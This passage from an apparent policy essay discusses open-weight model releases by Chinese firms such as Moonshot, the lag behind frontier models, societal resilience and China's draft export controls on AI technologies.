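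The K3 assessment suggests that governments can at least test quickly. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The K3 results came out a week after the model's launch. But the testers had no power to delay the release of the weights, which Moonshot published four days later as planned.

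Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that societal resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand harm, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Resilience helps against any model, because a well-secured hospital is harder to attack whether the model used is hosted, downloaded or stolen. But if institutions change slowly, they will also be slow to build these defences, and a lag of four to seven months gives them little time. Conditions on the newest models and investment in resilience therefore support each other, at least in cybersecurity.

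### Will China keep publishing its best models?

These calculations assume that companies will keep publishing strong models, and in 2026 the companies doing so were mostly Chinese. Some analysts expect Beijing to stop them. According to the research firm Trivium China, China's commerce ministry was reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) took similar reports as a sign that China was choosing to guard its best technology. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open-weight release of a model as capable as K3.

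The strongest evidence for this forecast came on 16 October, when China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data. A week later, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber data from K3.1 Pro. The timing is consistent with Moonshot anticipating the new rules, though the company gave its own safety reasons.

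So far, however, the releases have continued. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted closure since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. China also gains much from openness. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use, and counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a commercial strategy in which Chinese firms give away the weights and sell the products around them, making users dependent in another way.

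The draft has a large exception for AI technology already public through open source, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The exception clearly protects models already released, but it is less clear whether a company could publish a new model containing restricted technology and then rely on the exception, or would need permission first. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights while the draft was still open for comment, so that release is weak evidence about how the final rule will work.

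On this evidence, selective limits look more likely than a general halt. Beijing could withhold models with strong hacking or biological abilities while letting companies keep publishing models for coding and office work. The lag would then grow for dangerous abilities and stay short for commercial ones. Models already published would remain available, and developers elsewhere could still publish new ones.

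Even a complete halt would not restore an American supplier's leverage. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through an API. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling hosted access to their strongest models abroad. They could verify customers and watch for misuse, so criminals would again face checks. But a government that lost access to Claude could still turn to Kimi, on whatever conditions Moonshot and Beijing set.
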